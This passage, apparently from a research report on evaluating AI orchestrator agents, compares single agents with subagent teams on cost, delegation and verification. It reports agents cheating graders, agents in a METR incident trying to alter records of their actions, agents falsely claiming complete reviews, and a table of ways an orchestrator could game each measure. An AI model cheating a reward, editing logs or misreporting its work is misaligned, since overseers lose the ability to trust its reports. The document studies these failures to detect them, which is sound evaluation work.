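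When a monitor finds a cheat, the developer can repair the task or the grader instead of penalizing the run. The repair removes the reward for every cheat that used that flaw, including those the monitor missed. Until then, the developer can drop all attempts at that task from training, because dropping only the caught attempt would still reward any hidden cheat in the same group. Dropping them all discards some honest work, and cheats on tasks where the monitor noticed nothing will still be rewarded. If the monitor starts finding fewer cheats, a second monitor, built on a different model and never used in training, can help show whether cheating has actually fallen.

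The July incident gives some reason to protect the reasoning in particular. The agents wanted to change the record of their actions but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. METR isn't sure why, but one possibility it raises is that the agents never learned to guard their reasoning because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. METR could learn why agents joined the attack largely because they had written down their reasons. A developer that can penalize bad work through hidden tests and source checks loses fairly little by keeping the monitor that reads reasoning out of the reward.

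<!-- Note for the editor: the DeepMind case study is left out. The research tool barred the paper as "not to be used", and the only page on it was a press report of the same study. -->

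## Testing whether an orchestrator delegates well

An orchestrator's score does not show whether it delegates well. A single agent might have earned the same score for less money, or the score might depend on subagents and a grader that the orchestrator won't have in ordinary use. A developer can test for both, starting by giving the same tasks to a single agent.

### Comparing a team with one agent

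Vals AI made this comparison in October 2026 with GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model built 50 web applications from written specifications, both alone and with a team of up to five subagents at a time, at medium and at maximum reasoning effort. Browser agents clicked through each application, and the score is the share of their tests that passed. The cost per point below is the team's extra cost per application over the model working alone, divided by the points the team gained.

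| Model and effort | Single agent | Team | Points gained | Extra cost per point | Median minutes, single / team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6%, $1.22 | 84.9%, $3.07 | +7.3 | $0.25 | 12.4 / 11.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol, max | 89.0%, $4.82 | 90.4%, $8.54 | +1.4 | $2.66 | 38.4 / 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5%, $4.08 | 91.2%, $9.10 | −0.3 | no gain | 20.3 / 26.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 89.8%, $23.77 | 93.2%, $122 | +3.4 | $29 | 74.7 / 174.1 |

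Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and only the gain in the first row is statistically significant (p = 0.005, still significant after correcting for four comparisons). Its 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 12.4 points, so each point gained cost between $0.15 and $0.80. The other intervals include zero, so those teams may have gained nothing. If Opus's 3.4-point gain is real, showing it would take about 100 applications, and the extra 50 would cost roughly $7,300.

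Most of the extra cost came from context. Each subagent keeps its own copy of the specification and its own working state, and resends both with every model call. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents read a median of 224 million cached tokens per application, compared with 55 million for the single agent.

A developer could spend the money on more reasoning instead. Raising a single Sol agent from medium to maximum effort added 11.4 points for $3.60, or $0.32 a point. The medium-effort team cost slightly less per point but scored 84.9%, while the single agent at maximum effort scored 89% and took three times as long. For Opus, neither more effort nor a team made a significant difference. A developer could also change the model, since one Opus agent at medium effort did about as well as Sol's best team for less than half the price.

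Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, compared a single agent with a team at equal cost by scoring the work in progress every five minutes. The 60 tasks, drawn at random from the benchmarks NL2Repo and ProgramBench, each asked for a whole program or library. A GPT-5.6 Sol team finished 2.9 points ahead of a single agent on NL2Repo at 3.8 times the cost, and 1.2 points ahead on ProgramBench at 3.2 times the cost. After each had spent $3, the single agent scored about 67% on both benchmarks, while the team scored 32% on NL2Repo and 0% on ProgramBench, where nothing passes until the parts have been joined into a working program.

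A single agent can sometimes get part of a team's advantage for less money. On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, Lyu and colleagues added a short instruction telling a single Sol agent to try out the original program thoroughly before writing its own, and to check every recorded behaviour before finishing. Its average score rose by 6.7 points at 50% higher cost, whereas a team gained 8.8 points at 275% higher cost. The median gains were only 1.3 and 4.9 points, so a few tasks account for much of both average gains. The instruction did not help the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, which already works longer before it stops, and the team's gain with that model shrank to 2.8 points.

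A fair test should give the single agent the same advice about checking that the team gets. Vals AI told its team leads to verify the result but apparently didn't tell the single agents to, so some of Sol's 7.3 points may have come from that instruction.

Two smaller studies reached different results on whether a team still beats a single agent when their budgets are equal. Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, tuned the prompts of a planner, an executor and a critic with the same number of model calls as they used to tune one agent. On simulated household tasks the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, which is no real difference, and the team used 1.8 times as many calls per task. All three roles ran on the same 7-billion-parameter model, so none had much knowledge that the others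 lacked. Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, let a single Claude Haiku 4.5 agent keep revising until it had spent as much as a team led by the same model. The team still won on three of four tasks, scoring 40.5 against 31.3 on writing long surveys. But the lead agent could choose among six models for its subagents, so the team's advantage may come from the choice of models.

### When extra subagents help

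Subagents help most when the work divides cleanly and one agent would struggle with it. *MAS-Orchestra*, the training method described earlier, came with synthetic problems whose structure was controllable. With weak subagents, its orchestrator beat a single agent on most kinds of problem, but not on long chains where each step depends on the last. With a stronger subagent model, the advantage disappeared except on problems containing planted false notes, which a single agent tended to accept as true. Lyu and colleagues similarly found that GPT-6.1 Sol's median gain from a team was 8.4 points on hard ProgramBench tasks and 1.0 on the rest.

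How the lead agent divides the work also matters. CooperBench (2026) gave agents pairs of features to add to the same code. A single agent completed both features 56% of the time, two agents that shared only a code repository 51%, and a team with a lead and a shared task list 61%. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) tested agents on a task graded by the income an AI server earns per hour of graphics-processor time. When it required them to delegate at least five tasks, Opus 5.5's income rose from $7.31 to $10.32 an hour, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from $9.70 to $2.09. Sol's lead did all the graphics-processor work itself, so every experiment had to wait for it, and it completed 8 full tests instead of 21. These comparisons are between individual runs, but a drop as large as Sol's is unlikely to be due to chance.

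It is less clear how the number of subagents should grow with the budget. *AIRA_2* (2026) estimated that the best number for one research system rises with the square root of the computing budget, so doubling the budget calls for about 1.4 times as many subagents. The estimate applies only to that system's design, in which subagents explore separate solutions and never wait for one another. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) found that several teams working independently beat both one big team and many lone agents, but picking the best team's result is hard without a reliable checker.

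Using cheaper workers is the other way to improve the economics. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 on BrowseComp as a planner that handed the searches to Claude Sonnet 5, and together they reached 96% of Fable's solo performance at 46% of its cost. On SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, Sonnet did the work and consulted Fable about once per task, which reached 92% of Fable's solo performance at 63% of its cost. A buyer would also want to know how Sonnet performs alone.

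Lyu and colleagues got worse results with cheap workers. A Sol lead with subagents running GPT-5.6 Luna, which costs about a twentieth as much per token, scored about two points lower than a single Sol agent on both benchmarks and cost more. I suspect the task explains the difference. A search result is usable as soon as it comes back, but a module of code has to fit the other modules, and the expensive lead has to repair it when it doesn't.

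### Separating the amount of delegation from its benefit

Logs make it easy to count subagents, so developers may be tempted to treat a busy team as a good one. Gao and colleagues measure the amount and the benefit separately:

parallelism rate = average number of subagents running, over the time when at least one is running

parallelism gain = (time of all model calls + time of all tool calls) / actual running time.

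Suppose a lead spends 1 minute writing briefs, three subagents work in parallel for 10, 8 and 4 minutes, and the lead spends 3 minutes assembling the report. The job takes 14 minutes. The rate is 22/10 = 2.2 and the gain is 26/14 = 1.9.

Gao and colleagues tested ten models as orchestrators. Kimi K2.5 had the highest rate, but its gain was no higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer subagents at once. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain and a moderate rate.

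The gain compares the team with the same work done in series, so duplicated work raises it. If the lead launches two more subagents that spend 10 minutes repeating the others' searches, the rate rises to 4.2 and the gain to 3.3, but the job still takes 14 minutes and the report is no better. Moonshot's critical steps avoid this problem, and so does dividing a single agent's time by the team's time. If one agent needs 18 minutes, the speed-up is 1.3 with or without the extra subagents. By this measure, Vals AI's Sol team was 1.4 times as fast as one agent at maximum effort, and the Opus team was less than half as fast.

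SwarmBench forbids the lead to use tools or answer questions itself, so it can't test how well the lead chooses when to delegate. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 166 office-style tasks, 89 of which its annotators marked as needing subagents. The under-delegation rate is the share of those 89 on which the lead launched no subagents. The over-delegation rate is the share of the other 77 on which it launched at least one. GPT-5.6 Sol under-delegated on 7.8% and over-delegated on 93.5%. Kimi K3 under-delegated on 50.5% and over-delegated on 16.8%. It was the only one of eight models whose delegated runs beat a single agent on success, steps and cost together.

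Those labels record what the annotators thought would split well, which may not be what benefits from delegation. Ding and colleagues gave one model the annotators' plans, and it followed them almost perfectly. It succeeded about as often as a single agent and took about 13% fewer critical steps on the tasks it solved, but cost more than three times as much. A developer would do better to compare the team with a single agent on each task, and label the task as suited to delegation only if the team's gain is worth the extra money.

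It also helps to check that the gain came from delegation. Ding and colleagues compared individual runs and found 625 cases in which the setup with subagents available did better than the single agent. In 305 of them, the lead had launched no subagents.

### Counting the errors that get through

A team may cost little and finish quickly because its orchestrator accepts whatever the subagents send. To measure this, the developer needs to know which subagent reports are wrong, either because the tasks have known answers or because the developer planted the errors. The table shows invented results for two orchestrators, each running 20 tasks with five subagents. Each orchestrator received 100 subagent reports, 20 of which were wrong.

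| Measure (invented results) | Quick orchestrator | Careful orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Finished reports that the grader passes | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Tasks whose verdict changes on a second run | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Wrong subagent reports accepted | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Correct subagent reports rejected | 1 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| Checks made per error corrected | 10 / 4 = 2.5 | 56 / 14 = 4 |
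| Runs with unfinished work that disclose it | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The two orchestrators have identical pass rates, so the grader evidently misses most of what separates them. The quick orchestrator looks better on checks per error corrected because it checks only the most suspicious reports. The careful one makes 46 more checks and corrects 10 more errors, or 4.6 extra checks per additional error, but it also throws away seven more good reports. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much an error harms the user.

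Researchers have published results for most of these measures, though not always for orchestrators. The best evidence on repeated runs comes from Lyu and colleagues, who found that two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average, more than the average gap between team and single agent. On 10 of 30 tasks, the team won in one repetition and lost in the other. Averages over many tasks vary less. Gao and colleagues repeated several settings five times, and the scores on sets of 50 tasks had standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.6 points. But a single task can still account for much of an average gain. GPT-6.1 Sol's team beat its single agent by 4.7 points on average, and 2.5 of those points came from one task on which the single agent scored 13% and the team 88%. The median gain was 1.5 points.

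The published figures for **wrong work accepted and correct work rejected** come from agents that check finished work. In *TeamBench* (2026), a separate verifier accepted 49.4% of failing work and rejected 6.6% of valid work. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a final verifier on retail tasks accepted 39% of wrong results and rejected 17% of correct ones. Checking is worthwhile when the detection rate minus the false rejection rate is high enough. If either verifier served as the grader in training, that difference would be about 44 percentage points, compared with the 21 required in the earlier ten-subtask example.

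Some verifiers err the other way, by rejecting good work. *Veritas* (2026) tested programs that AI agents had written to check other agents' work on 33 command-line tasks. Most of the systems, including Veritas itself, rejected more than half of the official reference solutions. Veritas also rejected 97% of submissions that did nothing, so a test using only those submissions would have made it look excellent. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) explains why the two errors should be counted separately. If the verifier supplies the reward, accepting bad work can reinforce it, while rejecting good work slows learning but doesn't reward failure.

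Nobody seems to have published **checks per error corrected** for an orchestrator. The nearest result is for Dylan and colleagues' critic, which commented 163 times on the test tasks but never changed the executor's decision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) shows why the measure should count corrections rather than detections. Of the failed runs of Magentic-One, a team led by an orchestrator, 90% contained evidence against the error that the agents didn't use. In 41% of them, the system detected a problem but didn't respond effectively.

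The choice of what to check can matter as much as the number of checks. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* presents a mathematical model whose worst case is a shared failure that makes nearly every subagent wrong. In that case, with the same number of checks, random checking leaves 9.4% of verdicts wrong, checking close votes leaves 10.0%, and checking where it should remove the most error leaves 6.7%.

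A developer should also find out which agent introduced the errors in the finished report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares each agent's sentences only with what that agent received, then traces each bad sentence in the final report back to the agent where it first went wrong. In NVIDIA's AI-Q research system, the agents that wrote research notes made mistakes in 71% of sampled sentences and the orchestrator in 31%. Yet 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator. Most were missing or incomplete citations, and about 31% were claims its inputs didn't support. The automatic verdict matched human judgement on 76% of sentences, so the method is better for finding the weak agent than for deciding which agent caused a particular error.

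### Does the orchestrator disclose what it left undone?

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files that fitted within each model's context. A file counted as read if the agent or any subagent had seen a single line unique to it. Even so, 68% of the 1,140 runs missed at least one file. In 80% of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap.

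In a separate experiment with six models, requiring subagents raised the share of runs that covered every file. But among reviews that were still incomplete, misleading accounts became more common for the Claude models and stayed near 100% for the GPT models. The orchestrator may not know what its subagents skipped. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

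Whether an agent admits gaps in its review doesn't measure how good the review is. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted, compared with 58% for agents that falsely claimed a full review and 32% for agents that had opened every file. But users of the agents that admitted a gap at least knew to look again.

An admission of incomplete work is still better evidence than a claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with logs of what they had done. Nine reports conflicted with the logs, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial work or failure conflicted with the logs. But an admission can be false too. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), lead agents declared files "not provided" when a teammate had them and the lead agent had never asked. The user would take that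 for honesty, so the developer has to check admissions against the log as well as claims of success.

### Changing the subagents, the tasks and the grader

An orchestrator can do well on every measure described so far because it has learned the particular test. The developer should change one part of the test at a time and track both the score and the orchestrator's behavior, such as how often it opens a source. When Malenfant changed the hidden pattern in the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, perfect scores turned into failures, which is the clearest evidence against relying on the score alone.

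The subagents are the easiest thing to change when testing an orchestrator. *MAS-Orchestra* trained its orchestrator with subagents that reasoned briefly, then tested it with the same subagents reasoning at length. Scores did not improve, because the longer reasoning ran past the context limit. A developer can also take a subagent that was reliable in training and make it give wrong answers a third of the time. A good orchestrator should start to check that subagent more, while one that has only learned to trust it will not.

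Sometimes a test only needs to change a subagent's name. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a test in which the orchestrator chooses among four subagents, each shown with an identity, and the researchers record whether it checks their advice late, in the wrong place or not at all. If the orchestrator checks the same reports less under a famous name, it is judging the subagent by its name. The developer should also run the subagents both alone and together, since Vaid's agents behaved so differently in teams.

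Delegation habits don't always carry over to other kinds of task. Gao and colleagues extracted lessons on delegation from GPT-5.4's runs and put them in Claude Haiku 4.5's context. Lessons from any of four tasks improved its long surveys. On wide web searches, only lessons from that same task helped, raising the score from 19.1 to 23.6. Lessons from a task on reading many documents lowered it to 11.4.

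Changing the grader can change the result for the same team. On NL2Repo, whose tests check modules separately, Lyu and colleagues' team of agents scored 47% after five minutes and the single agent 17%. On ProgramBench, whose tests run the whole program, both were at zero after five minutes, and the team never took an early lead. For a research report, the developer could grade once with a model that reads only the report and once with people who open the sources. If the two orchestrators in the invented table tie under the first grader, the second should separate them. The developer can also tell the orchestrator that nobody will grade a run and see whether it still checks the work.

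### If a measure became a training reward

The measures work partly because nobody has trained the orchestrator to score well on them. Each would be fairly easy to game, but gaming one usually shows up in another.

| Measure used as a reward | How an orchestrator could raise it without delegating better | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over a single agent | Do worse when working alone, if the same model plays both parts | The solo score of an earlier version |
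| Cost per point gained | Skip checks that the grader doesn't reward | Wrong reports accepted |
| Under- and over-delegation rates | Launch one token subagent on tasks that look divisible | Speed-up and score against a single agent |
| Parallelism rate | Keep idle subagents open | Parallelism gain |
| Parallelism gain | Run useless work alongside the slowest subagent | Total cost, time against a single agent |
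| Agreement between repeated runs | Give the same safe, thin answer every time | The score |
| Few wrong reports accepted | Reject nearly everything | Correct reports rejected |
| Few correct reports rejected | Accept nearly everything | Wrong reports accepted |
| Few checks per error corrected | Check only reports that are obviously bad | Wrong reports accepted |
| Disclosure of unfinished work | Leave something trivial undone and admit it, or add a stock disclaimer | Coverage in the log |
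| Few errors traced to the orchestrator | Paste in subagents' reports unedited | Total errors in the finished report |

An orchestrator rewarded both for rejecting the wrong report in a pair and for accepting the correct one can't earn the full reward by treating every report the same way. It has to tell them apart, at least among the errors that the developer knows about. Because it may learn to spot only the kinds of errors the developer planted, the developer also needs a set of errors that is never used in training, preferably real ones that subagents made and a person found.
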